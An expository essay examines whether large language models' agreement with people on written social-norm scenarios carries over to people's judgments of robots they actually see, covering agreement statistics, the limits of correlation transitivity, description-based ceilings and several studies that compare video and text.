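# Written norm scenarios and people's judgments of robots they observe

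## What a written norm scenario measures, and what people judge when they see a robot

Robots that carry medicine through a hospital or guide visitors around a museum work among people who have expectations about how anyone there should behave. A robot that drives between people who are talking can finish its delivery on time and still be unwelcome. Developers therefore want to know, before the robot moves, whether people would find an action fitting. They can find out inexpensively by describing the action in a sentence and asking a large language model, the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rate it. Researchers usually test such ratings against those of people who read the same sentence. People who meet a robot, however, see a machine of a certain size pass at a certain speed. Whether agreement on the sentences predicts their reaction is an empirical question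 with several parts.

### Norms and vignettes

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about what one should or should not do in a given situation. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) define a norm more exactly, for use in programming, by five parts: a community, a context, an action, a force (how strongly people demand of each other that they do it or refrain) and a prevalence (how far people actually comply). The demand separates a norm from a habit. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but people in a coffee shop do insist that others stand in line.

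The norms people name depend heavily on the place. Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and asked them to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. For each of eight places, the researchers kept the ten most common answers. Of the resulting 80 "supposed to" answers, 70 came up for only one place.

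A test of norm knowledge has to name a situation along with the action, and it usually does this with a vignette, a short written description of both that people or models judge. Social scientists have used vignettes since the 1970s. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, a vignette experiment on mothers' choices, repeats a standard definition, a "short, carefully constructed description of a person, object, or situation". Vignettes are attractive because a researcher can change one element, hold the others fixed and see what happens to the answers. In norm research the answer is typically an appropriateness rating, a score on a fixed scale for how fitting an action is in its situation.

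Text is one medium for presenting an action to the person who judges it. Others are pictures, video, virtual reality and live encounters. Malle and colleagues propose using several media to teach a robot norms. People would first correct the robot's proposed actions in a text game, then watch a simulated robot in virtual reality, and only then meet the physical robot. The researchers want to move beyond text because it does not fully convey the visual and spatial details that affect which norm applies.

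A change of medium introduces two further distinctions, execution and manner. An execution is one way of carrying out a described action, with its own path, speed, timing and gestures. Manner is how an agent carries out an action, as distinct from which action it is. In an example from Malle and colleagues, a listener is equally informed whether information is delivered politely or bluntly, but people value the polite version more.

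Acceptance is people's readiness to tolerate, use, help or go along with a robot. Researchers measure it by what people say or do. It can differ from an appropriateness rating. For example, someone may rate a delivery robot's shortcut as slightly inappropriate and still step aside for it.

### How to score agreement

Agreement is how closely a model's ratings match people's ratings of the same items. A model can match people well in rank order (which actions are rated above which) but badly in level (how high the ratings are), or the reverse. In an invented example, people and three models rate four robot actions from 0 to 9.

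| Robot action | People's average | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for people to leave the elevator | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Passes behind someone at a desk | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Beeps at a slow walker | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Drives between two people who are talking | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.4 |
| *Rank correlation with people* | | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| *Variance explained* | | 100% | 64% | 100% |
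| *Mean absolute error* | | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

A rank correlation replaces each rating with its rank and compares the ranks. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). Model A's ratings are all one point too low, but their order is right, so its correlation is 1. Model B swaps the two middle actions, which lowers its correlation to 0.8.

Variance explained (R²) is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is the share of the variation in people's average ratings that the best straight-line fit to the model's ratings can reproduce. Unlike a rank correlation, it depends on the spacing of the ratings. It doesn't reflect whether the model's ratings are too high or too low overall, or whether they are too spread out or too close together. Model C has a perfect R² even though its ratings span only 1.2 points.

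Mean absolute error, the simplest of the three measures, is the average size of the difference between the model's and people's ratings of each action, regardless of sign. Models A and B both have an error of one point, although only A ranks the actions in the same order as people do.

The measure that matters depends on how the robot uses the rating. If it picks the best of several available actions, the ratings only need to put the actions in the right order. If it acts only when the rating reaches 6, the ratings themselves must be accurate, and a robot using Model C would never act.

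### A test with 555 scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of a vignette comparison. Its 555 scenarios combine 37 everyday behaviors (such as reading, flirting, belching and drinking water) with 15 situations (such as in church, on a bus, at a job interview and in one's own room). The human ratings come from a survey of 555 people in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

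The researchers asked GPT-4.5, a leading OpenAI model of early 2025, for five estimates per scenario and averaged them. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages (a correlation of about 0.94). The model's mean absolute error was 0.68 points, lower than that of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give, its error was still lower than that of 553 participants. Some of the remaining error comes from uncertainty in the human averages, which had a median standard error of 0.32.

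A second study, in August 2025, gave three newer models the same test. The error was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4. With rounded estimates, each model beat at least 96% of participants. GPT-5 explained the most variance of any model, 91%, but had a larger error than the older GPT-4.5, because its estimates matched the pattern slightly better but were slightly further off in their overall level.

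The models' individual errors are more informative than the averages. The table gives people's average rating for five of the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 was least accurate, and how far each model's estimate was above or below that rating.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
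| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

The newer models were roughly right about waving, but all four models erred in the same direction on kissing and mumbling. Across the whole set, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, so comparing one model's answers with another's is a weaker check than it would be if their errors were independent.

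Strimling and colleagues offer explanations that they call speculative. People who rated "read in church" probably thought of hymns and scripture, while the models' low estimates would fit someone absorbed in a private book. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but in a movie theater it is the considerate way to talk. Both explanations depend on how the action is done. A rater has to imagine a hymnal or a paperback before rating "read in church", because the phrase does not specify what is being read. The researchers removed one such ambiguity by explaining in the models' prompt that writing on a bus means writing while riding it, not writing on its surface. If these explanations are right, a vignette rating measures how fitting people find the version of the action they imagine, averaged over people who may imagine different versions.

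### Whose judgment, of whom

The claim that a model beat every participant needs care because the models and participants had different tasks. The models predicted the group's average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. If half of a group rates an action 9 and the other half rates it 5, the average is 7. Everyone in the group misses it by two points, while a predictor that answers 7 has no error. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that an appropriateness rating is largely a report of what the rater takes the shared standard to be. They also list the mismatch as a limitation and suggest asking people to predict the average too. Until someone does, the 89% result is better supported than the ranking against individuals.

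An average also doesn't show how much people disagree, which matters for a robot that meets people one at a time. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark of how a companion robot should behave, compares people's choices of action with those of several language models. The models' choices were less varied, even after the researchers matched the number of responses in each scenario.

More important for robots, every actor in the 555 scenarios was a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) suggests that the type of actor can affect people's judgments. One of its experiments used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. Participants rated the dictator's choices as less appropriate overall when a language model made them than when a person did, but the choice they found most appropriate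 stayed the same. Dividing money is very different from driving down a corridor, so we can learn little about robots from the size of the shift, but we can hardly assume that norms for people apply unchanged to robots.

*LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), an admiring blog post about the 555-scenario study, points out that knowing a norm is different from following it. For a robot, the difference can be partly physical, because its software may select the action that people rate highest and its wheels may then carry it out too fast.

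The raters' country also matters. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three later models on 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The human ratings came from a survey of 25,422 people, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). Within a society, the models' estimates correlated with people's average ratings at 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model. For a single scenario compared across societies, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, and the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The models' advantage over individuals also shrank. Averaged over societies, they came closer to the local mean than 46% to 82% of respondents did.

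The samples were mostly students and not representative of their countries, though GPT-5's result was much the same when only students were included. The contrast between the two sets of correlations also applies to robots. A model can be very good at distinguishing scenarios but poor at distinguishing variants of the same scenario, and different executions of one robot action are variants of the same scenario.

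### One sentence, many executions

There is good reason to expect a low rating for the sentence "a robot drives between two people who are talking". People who stand and talk tend to arrange themselves so that each has equal and direct access to the space between them, an arrangement researchers call an F-formation. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021), a survey, describes this space, the o-space, as an empty area into which the participants generally look. According to *F-formation Detection* (2014), the definition requires that no obstacle invade it. A robot that drives through the o-space therefore disrupts the arrangement that makes the two people a conversational group, and a model trained on enough text about manners may well give the sentence a 2, as people might.

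Yet someone who has only the sentence does not know:

- how the two people stand, whether face to face at arm's length or side by side with room for a cart between them;
- how close the robot comes to either of them;
- how fast it goes, and whether it slows down on the approach;
- at what moment it passes, in the middle of a word or in a pause;
- what it sounds like, and whether it signals with a light, a beep or an "excuse me";
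- how big it is, what it looks like and whether the two have met it before;
- where the judge is: in the conversation, across the room or in front of a screen.

Some of these factors are known to affect people's judgments. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), which presents a dataset of appropriateness judgments of robot actions, cites evidence that people prefer a newly introduced robot to keep a social distance and are comfortable with it in their personal space only after some interaction. The preferred distance also depends on the robot's appearance.

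*Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) reports an experiment in which a robot passed participants in a narrow aisle of a mock convenience store built in a laboratory. The robot always began by stepping aside. It then either rotated its body to make room or did not, and either moved toward the participant during the crossing or waited. Each participant experienced all four combinations. The sentence "A robot passes a shopper in an aisle" describes all four equally well, so a model that rates that sentence gives every design the same rating.

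Even with only four speeds, four distances, four moments and the choice to signal or not, the robot in the conversation example has 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 possible executions. The two people talking might mind nearly all of them, in which case the single rating is adequate, or they might hardly notice a slow pass during a pause but be startled by a fast one. The sentence alone is not enough to tell which.

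### From a model's rating to a person's reaction

Getting from a model's number to what people do in a corridor takes four links, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Model to text rating. The model's rating of a vignette has to match the ratings of people who read the same vignette. The 555-scenario study tests this link, for human actors and American raters.
2. Text to video. People's ratings of the vignette have to match the ratings that people give when they watch a robot do what it describes. Here a particular execution replaces the imagined one. Some comparisons, among them *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), set a model directly against people who watched a robot, which tests this link and the one from model to text rating together.
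3. Video to live encounter. Ratings from people who watch a recording have to match those of people who share the room with the machine, hear it and may have to get out of its way.
4. Rating to action. What people say about the robot has to predict what they do: whether the two talkers step back to let it through, hold their ground, or take their next conversation somewhere else.

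## Why agreement on text does not by itself carry over to observed conduct

Suppose researchers collect three sets of ratings for the same forty robot actions. A model rates written descriptions of the actions, one group of people rates the same descriptions, and another group stands in a corridor and rates the actions as a robot performs them. The model's ratings correlate strongly with the readers' ratings, which correlate fairly well with the corridor ratings. The model may also predict the corridor ratings, but these two correlations guarantee much less about that than they seem to.

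### What two correlations imply about a third

If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. Correlation doesn't work this way. The blog post *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives the example of someone who drinks more beer and reads more books on vacation, but doesn't drink more beer when reading more.

Two correlations do put limits on the third. Call the model-to-text correlation a and the text-to-live correlation b. For the same items, the model-to-live correlation must lie between ab − s and ab + s, where s = √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a short proof:

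1. Rescale each set of ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This changes none of the correlations.
2. Write the model's ratings as a times the text ratings plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the text ratings. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − a²).
3. Write the live ratings in the same way, as b times the text ratings plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − b²).
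4. Multiply the two expressions and average over the items. The text parts contribute ab. The remainders contribute s times their own correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

If a = 0.82 and b = 0.60, two figures chosen only for illustration, then ab is 0.49 and s is 0.46, so the model-to-live correlation can be anything from about 0.03 to 0.95. The model could therefore be nearly useless for predicting live ratings in the corridor, or it could predict them far better than the readers do.

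The result depends on how the remainders are related, and therefore on why the model and the readers agree. A model might be even more sensitive to wording than readers are, and rate "beeps at a slow walker" lower because beeping sounds rude. That would pull the result below 0.49. The ratings of a model trained on many accounts of real encounters might instead reflect things that readers who have never met a robot miss, which would push the result above 0.49. If we know nothing about the remainders, ab is a sensible guess, because it is the average result when the three sets of ratings are otherwise unrelated.

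The limits can also be worked out geometrically, by treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.82 corresponds to 35 degrees and one of 0.60 to 53 degrees. In the worst case the angles add up, here to 88 degrees, just short of the 90 degrees at which the correlation is zero. In a chain of four correlations of 0.9 each, the angles can add up to 103 degrees, so the chain doesn't guarantee even a positive correlation between its two ends, although the product of the four correlations is 0.66.

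All of this assumes that both correlations come from the same items. In practice, they often come from different studies. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) examines this situation. If one laboratory measures *a* on etiquette scenarios and another measures *b* on robot videos, the limits computed from them need not hold for either set of items.

As models improve, a approaches 1 and the range narrows around b. With b still at 0.60, raising a from 0.82 to 0.94 gives a range of 0.29 to 0.84. A perfect match on text gives exactly 0.60, because the model then also reproduces everything that readers get wrong about the corridor.

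Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, measured a chain of this kind, but they changed the wording rather than the medium. They took 30 short moral scenarios and made a second version of each that looked similar but meant something different. In one, a man who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate one version or the other from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). On the original scenarios, the ratings of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correlated with people's at 0.99. People's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.54. Given these two figures, the correlation between the model's original ratings and people's ratings of the new versions had to lie between 0.42 and 0.65. It was 0.52, almost exactly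 the product of the other two.

The model did no better when it rated the new versions itself (0.53), because its ratings barely shifted with the changes. People's average rating for the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the model's moved from −3.90 to −3.82. The four models in the study are old, and current ones may well pick up such changes. But they can only pick up changes that appear in the text, and the description "passes behind someone at a desk" is the same however fast the robot moves.

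### The ceiling set by the description

How much this matters depends on how much people's ratings vary between executions of the same action. The invented table below uses the four robot actions and the averages from the earlier example of scoring agreement, but gives each action two executions. Each rating is an average over many observers, on the scale from 0 to 9.

| Described action | Careful execution | Careless execution | Average |
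|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for people to leave the elevator | 9 (well back from the doors) | 7 (right in front of the doors) | 8 |
| Passes behind someone at a desk | 9 (slowly, with room to spare) | 3 (fast, brushing the chair) | 6 |
| Beeps at a slow walker | 7 (one soft tone from a distance) | 1 (loudly, at the walker's heels) | 4 |
| Drives between two people who are talking | 3 (in a pause, after asking) | 1 (at full speed, in mid-sentence) | 2 |

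The variance of the eight ratings (the average squared distance from their mean of 5) is 10. The variance of the four action averages is 5. The between-description share, the part of the variation that is due to which action was described, is therefore 5/10, or 0.5. No predictor that sees only the descriptions can correlate with these ratings above 0.71, for the following reasons:

1. Each rating is the average for its action plus a deviation for the execution. The careless pass behind the desk, for example, is 6 − 3.
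2. The deviations within each action add up to zero. A predictor that sees only the description gives both executions the same number, so the deviations cancel out and add nothing to its correlation.
3. The predictor can therefore do no better than match the action averages perfectly, with 8, 6, 4 and 2.
4. Its correlation with the eight ratings is then the standard deviation of the averages divided by the standard deviation of all the ratings. That is √5/√10 = √0.5, or about 0.71.

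In general, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the between-description share. A share of 0.8 allows a correlation of 0.89, and a share of 0.2 allows only 0.45. An imperfect model's maximum is proportionally lower. If its estimates correlate with the action averages at 0.94, it can reach at most 0.94 × 0.71, or 0.66, in the table. Eriksson and colleagues also apply the square-root rule to chance differences between samples of respondents. In their survey of 90 societies, these differences alone limited even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.90 across societies.

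This ceiling applies to both large models and human readers, since neither can infer from a description what it leaves out, and polling more of them doesn't help. Longer descriptions do raise the ceiling. If the text specifies "slowly, with room to spare", some of the variation between executions becomes variation between descriptions. But the ceiling rises only as far as words can convey the difference, and two readers may imagine quite different speeds for "slowly". A vision-language model takes video frames as input along with text, so it has direct access to at least some of the execution.

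Two common study designs hide the problem. In one, researchers average the ratings of all executions of an action before comparing them with the model's. This removes the ceiling on the correlation, so a model can correlate perfectly with the averages, even though the robot performs only one execution at a time. In the other, researchers film only one execution of each action. Variation between executions then lowers the correlation, but researchers cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from that variation and how much from the model's error.

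### The same order at a different level

Even when ratings from text rank actions correctly, they can all be too high or too low. Medical statisticians have warned about this for decades. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people correlated at 0.94 and differed by only about 2 liters per minute on average. But for an individual, one device could be expected to read anywhere from about 80 liters per minute below the other to 76 above, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use.

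Suppose that people find every action in the table 1.5 points less fitting when a heavy machine does it next to them than when they read about it. The text ratings of 8, 6, 4 and 2 become live ratings of 6.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the correlation between the two sets is still 1. A robot that chooses the highest-rated available action will make the same choice with either set. But a robot that acts whenever the text rating is at least 6 will pass behind people at their desks, which they rate at only 4.5 when it happens.

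For the Dictator Game experiment described earlier, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports a shift in level, a "tilt" in the acceptability of the choices, but no shift in the norm.

Models also introduce their own distortions. The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested rated everyday behavior as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Within a society, their ratings also varied across scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as the survey ratings did. Neither distortion affects the correlation coefficient. Suppose a society's average rating is 0, and a model increases each rating's distance from that average by half, then subtracts 0.4. An action that people rate at 0.2, just on the acceptable side, then gets −0.1 and falls below a threshold of zero.

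A constant shift between written and live ratings is easy to correct. Bland and Altman point out that a consistent bias can be subtracted, and a modest number of live ratings would be enough to estimate it. A shift that varies between actions is harder to correct. If beeping bothers people much more in person than on paper but waiting bothers them equally in both, no single correction fits both actions, and a large enough difference between the shifts will also change how the actions rank.

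Plotting the difference between two sets of ratings against their average helps distinguish these cases. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) illustrates this with altered data in which the two raters differ in one direction at low values and in the other at high values. The pattern is visible in the difference plot but easy to miss in an ordinary scatterplot.

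### A narrower range of options

Collections of vignettes usually cover a very wide range of behavior. The 555 scenarios of Strimling and colleagues include fighting in church and drinking water in the park, and distinguishing between such different acts adds a good deal to a model's score. A delivery robot chooses between options that are much more alike, such as passing on the left or the right, or waiting ten seconds or asking someone to move, and people might find all of these more or less acceptable.

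A narrower range of values lowers a correlation even when the predictor's errors stay the same size. In the study of the breathing devices, the correlation was 0.94 for everyone, 0.88 for people with readings below 500 liters per minute and 0.90 for those above. Bland and Altman remark that it would be absurd to conclude that the devices agree less well in both groups than overall.

*Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index correlated at 0.85 overall but weakly or not at all among patients in the middle of the weight range. The study's researchers took this difference as a fact about those patients. Bland and Altman divided data from another population in the same way and found a lower correlation in every weight group than in the whole sample, because a quantity that hardly varies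 can't explain much of the variation in another.

We can calculate the size of the effect from the 89% of the variance that GPT-4.5 explained across the 555 scenarios. If we kept only scenarios in which its estimates were one third as spread out, and its errors stayed the same size, the explained variance would shrink to a ninth, from 89 parts to about 10, while the unexplained variance would stay at 11. The model would then explain 47% of the variance, and its correlation with people would drop from 0.94 to 0.69, although it would be no less accurate on any scenario.

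When a robot chooses between actions, the size of the model's error relative to the gap between people's ratings of those actions matters more than the correlation. GPT-4.5's errors averaged 0.68 points. If they are independent and normally distributed, the model would misorder two actions that people rate four points apart about once in 2,000 cases, and two actions rated one point apart about once in five. These figures apply only to people's ratings of written scenarios.

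The ceiling from the previous section also falls if the robot's only options are the two best actions in the table, waiting for the elevator and passing behind the desk. The four ratings are then 9, 7, 9 and 3. Their variance is 6, and the variance of the two averages is 1, so the between-description share drops from a half to a sixth and the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.41. The share therefore depends on which actions and executions the researchers include, and a test with very different actions can make the manner of execution look unimportant.

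The survey of 90 societies shows something like the effect of range in real data. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models tracked differences between societies better on scenarios where societies differed more. All else equal, the correlation was about 0.06 higher when the standard deviation between societies was 0.1 points higher.

The models also did better on behavior that people tend to criticize as vulgar, even after the researchers accounted for range. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behavior. If that is right, models could have a similar problem with manner, since people probably write more about whether to interrupt a conversation than about how many centimeters to leave when passing one.

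### The case for written scenarios

Someone who defends written scenarios can accept this arithmetic and still object that it treats the wrong thing as error. The five-part definition of a norm given earlier includes an action but not its path or speed. Many of the norms that matter most for robots likewise concern the action itself. A hospital robot shouldn't read out a patient's diagnosis in the waiting room, and a cleaning robot shouldn't film people in a locker room. Doing either slowly or with a friendly chime wouldn't make it acceptable. For such norms, the between-description share and the ceiling are both close to 1, and a description contains nearly everything a judge needs.

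On this view, the variation between executions is mostly noise from one particular machine. A robot that passes behind a desk may get a low rating because a wheel squeaks or because it brakes with a jerk, and the next model may do neither. Researchers who film a single robot can't easily separate people's opinion of the action from their reaction to these flaws, which a written item leaves out. Written items are also very easy to add, whereas filming all 555 scenarios in just two executions each would take 1,110 videos.

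There is also good evidence that text contains a lot of knowledge about which action to take. Strong theories of embodied cognition, which hold that concepts grow out of bodily experience, would predict that a system without a body can't understand social rules well. Strimling and colleagues argue that their results count against these theories, because the models learned from language to predict people's judgments.

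Unlike that study, a later one gave people and models the same task, which was to estimate what others would say. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) reports that six models, tested on the same 555 scenarios, clearly beat the average performance of 320 people. Even when estimating others' answers, people often gave extreme right-or-wrong ones. Averaging several people's estimates improved them greatly, while averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models made similar errors. Combinations of people and models did best. A developer who wants to know what a robot should do in a strange situation may therefore get a better answer from a model than from a colleague, and a still better one by combining the answers of the model and several colleagues.

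Text does better in the invented table than the correlation ceiling of 0.71 suggests. Of the 24 pairs that match an execution of one action with an execution of another, the order of the descriptions is right in 17 and wrong in 3, and the other 4 are ties.

The defense works as long as the gap between two actions is larger than any difference their execution can make. In the table, the worst way to wait for the elevator gets a 7 and the best way to drive between two talkers gets a 3, so the descriptions alone are enough to tell which action is better. They aren't enough to choose between passing behind the desk and beeping at the slow walker. Passing behind the desk has the higher average, but a careless pass gets a 3 and a soft beep from a distance gets a 7. Text is also insufficient when the action is already decided. If a robot has to get down a corridor with people in it, the developer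 still has to decide its speed, distance and timing.

Whether a robot's squeaking wheel counts as noise in the data depends on what a study is meant to find out. A researcher who studies norms in general can treat the squeak as an accident of one machine, but people in a hospital that has bought forty of these machines will hear it every day. If the hospital wants to know whether its patients will tolerate its robots, it needs ratings of those robots, squeak included. If a standards committee wants to know whether any robot should enter a patient's room without knocking, written scenarios are the better tool, provided that readers' answers don't depend on which robot they imagine.

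Vignette ratings don't measure how much people's judgments of an action vary with the way it is carried out, so they can't show which pairs of actions are like the elevator and the talkers and which are like the desk and the beep. Finding out requires showing people several executions of the same action and measuring how much their ratings change.

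## Comparisons in which people watched the robot and the model read or saw it

Most tests of what language models know about robot conduct use only text. For instance, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, had people read a short paragraph in which someone gives a robot a norm-violating command, and compared their views on the best answer with GPT-4's. In a few studies, however, people watched a robot on video or looked at a picture of one, while the model received a description, a transcript or a handful of frames. Differences between people's judgments and the model's in these studies can come from the model, the change of medium or both.

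### Sixteen robot videos and their descriptions

*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?*, from the GPT-4 era, is the study closest to the question. The human ratings in its first experiment come from *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In that study, 186 participants watched 16 videos of a robot. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the robot should now apologize, explain why it acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment.

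According to the methods section of the comparison with language models and the abstract of the original study, these participants watched videos. The comparison's results section instead describes them as judging "a textual scenario description", as the models did, which would make this one more test within text. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, list all 16 videos. Four show an ordinary success. In the other twelve, the robot makes a mistake, is uncertain, moves inefficiently, can't do what someone asked, runs into something unforeseen or violates a norm, with two videos for each.

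The language models got a one- or two-sentence description of each video, taken from the original paper. In one, the robot drives between two people who are talking, and they have to step back to make room. The rest of the prompt followed the wording of the participants' questionnaire. The human data were still unpublished, so no model could have memorized them.

GPT-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. The correlation was highest for when the robot should ask for help (0.94) and lowest for when it should simply carry on (0.66). The older GPT-3.5 averaged 0.54, and the larger of two open Llama 2 models averaged 0.42. There were only 16 situations, and a single correlation of 0.82 over that many items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.94.

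GPT-4 matched the order of people's ratings much better than their level. It nearly always gave a 4 or a 5 to having the robot say what was happening or what it would do next, including in many situations where people rated these options between 1 and 3. On average, it rated the two options 1.8 points higher than people did on the 1-to-5 scale. A robot that spoke whenever GPT-4's rating reached 4 would speak in nearly every situation.

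The researchers then repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Instead of the descriptions, it received a transcript of anything said in the video and one frame every three seconds, about eight per video. The average correlation dropped to 0.57.

To find out why, they asked the model to describe each video, and it described half of them correctly. It recognized a robot knocking something over, an out-of-order sign and a user smiling at a joke. When the robot moved its arm awkwardly or took a roundabout route, the model's description mentioned only that the robot eventually succeeded. The model also mistook an empty box for a successful grasp, and missed that the robot drove so close to people that they had to move out of its way.

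Some of this may be due to the sampling. A robot moving at half a meter per second travels a meter and a half between frames, and someone can step aside and back in that time. But the researchers had checked that a person could still make out each situation from the selected frames, so the information was there. Apart from the empty box, most of what the model missed about the robot's movement can be seen only by comparing one frame with the next.

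### What the descriptions already contained

The 0.82 figure is the closest thing to evidence that agreement on written scenarios extends to conduct people observe. The model ranked the situations in much the same order as people did, even though it read about them while people watched. The evidence falls short for a few reasons, most importantly that the model relied on a description by someone who had already watched the robot.

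Whoever wrote the descriptions knew what happened in the videos and included the fact that mattered. The description of the slow grasp includes the words "unnecessary and slow movements". The description of the interrupted conversation even gives the two people's reaction, which isn't available to a robot before it drives between them, when it has only its plan. The drop to 0.57 fits this explanation. GPT-4 seems to have identified quite well what a robot should say after forcing people aside, but it didn't detect from the frames that the robot had done so.

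The experiment also paired each description with only one video, so GPT-4 never had to rate both a careful and a careless pass through the conversation from the same sentence. Such differences in execution therefore didn't limit how closely its ratings could match people's.

People rated what the robot should say or do next, not whether what they had just seen was acceptable. The two questions are related, since people who want an apology presumably think something went wrong. But *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* reports that an explanation was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except plain success. People wanted one from a robot that couldn't reach a high shelf as well as from one that drove through a conversation, though only the second had been rude. GPT-4 did worse on this distinction. When the researchers ranked the types of situation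 by how much each called for an explanation, norm violations were the one outlier in GPT-4's ranking, which placed them too high.

The mix of videos probably helped the model too. Four of the 16 show a robot doing its job, and it takes little social sense to judge that these call for no apology or help. Only two show a norm violation, which is too few for a meaningful correlation.

In the second experiment of the same paper, people and models both judged written behaviors, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present. GPT-4 rated how desirable, intentional and surprising the behaviors were, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 on average. The correlation was 0.81 after the researchers reworded the items to rule out memorization. The 0.83 for readers is close to the 0.82 for viewers, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence because the two experiments differ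 in their items, questions and participants. Measuring the effect of the medium would require one group of people to read the 16 descriptions and another to watch the 16 videos.

The second experiment also included behaviors that people judge differently depending on whether a robot or a human performs them. GPT-4 did badly on these because it tended to give a behavior the same score whoever performed it. The differences between its scores for robots and humans correlated with the differences between people's scores at 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprisingness. This is a reason for caution about applying results from scenarios with human actors, such as the 555 of Strimling and colleagues, to robots.

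### Putting the distances into the text

Researchers can add the robot's distance from people to a description that leaves it out. Zhang and Soh (2023) tried this in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, using the dataset from *Mind Your Manners!*. For each of the 800 items in the dataset's test set, 15 people looked at a picture of a simulated living room with a robot in it and rated how appropriate a certain action would be, from 1 to 5. The models read a description of the same room that included the number of people, the radius of any group they formed and distances in meters.

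The better-known of the two models, a variant of GPT-3.5, matched the majority of raters on whether an action was acceptable in 73% of items, about as often as an individual rater did (74%). Its numerical ratings were also slightly closer to people's than the ratings from a specialized model trained on the dataset.

The average combines very different results for different actions. The model agreed with the majority 96% of the time for carrying small objects, but 56% for vacuuming and 52% for mopping, the two actions that intrude most on people's space. Zhang and Soh's error figures imply that people accepted vacuuming in about 45% of the scenes and mopping in 44%, while the model accepted them in 83% and 92%. A rule that always rejected both would have matched the majority in 55% and 56% of cases, so the model's knowledge of manners gave it no meaningful advantage for these two actions.

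Zhang and Soh went through 89 of the failures and found 56 in which the robot would clearly have invaded someone's personal space, for instance because a person was standing in the area to be cleaned. When they asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone, both got all 56 wrong. The GPT-3.5 variant got 15 right when prompted to reason step by step. In one of its wrong answers, it correctly repeated that the nearest person was 0.53 meters away and that the working area measured 2 meters, but concluded that there was no intrusion.

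This failure differs from GPT-4's trouble with the video frames because the text gave the relevant fact in numbers and the models couldn't use it. They are several generations old, and a current model would probably compare 0.53 with 2 correctly. It would still be unclear whether the model's ratings fall with distance at the same rate as people's do. The comparison would also still leave out motion, because the people in this dataset were looking at still images.

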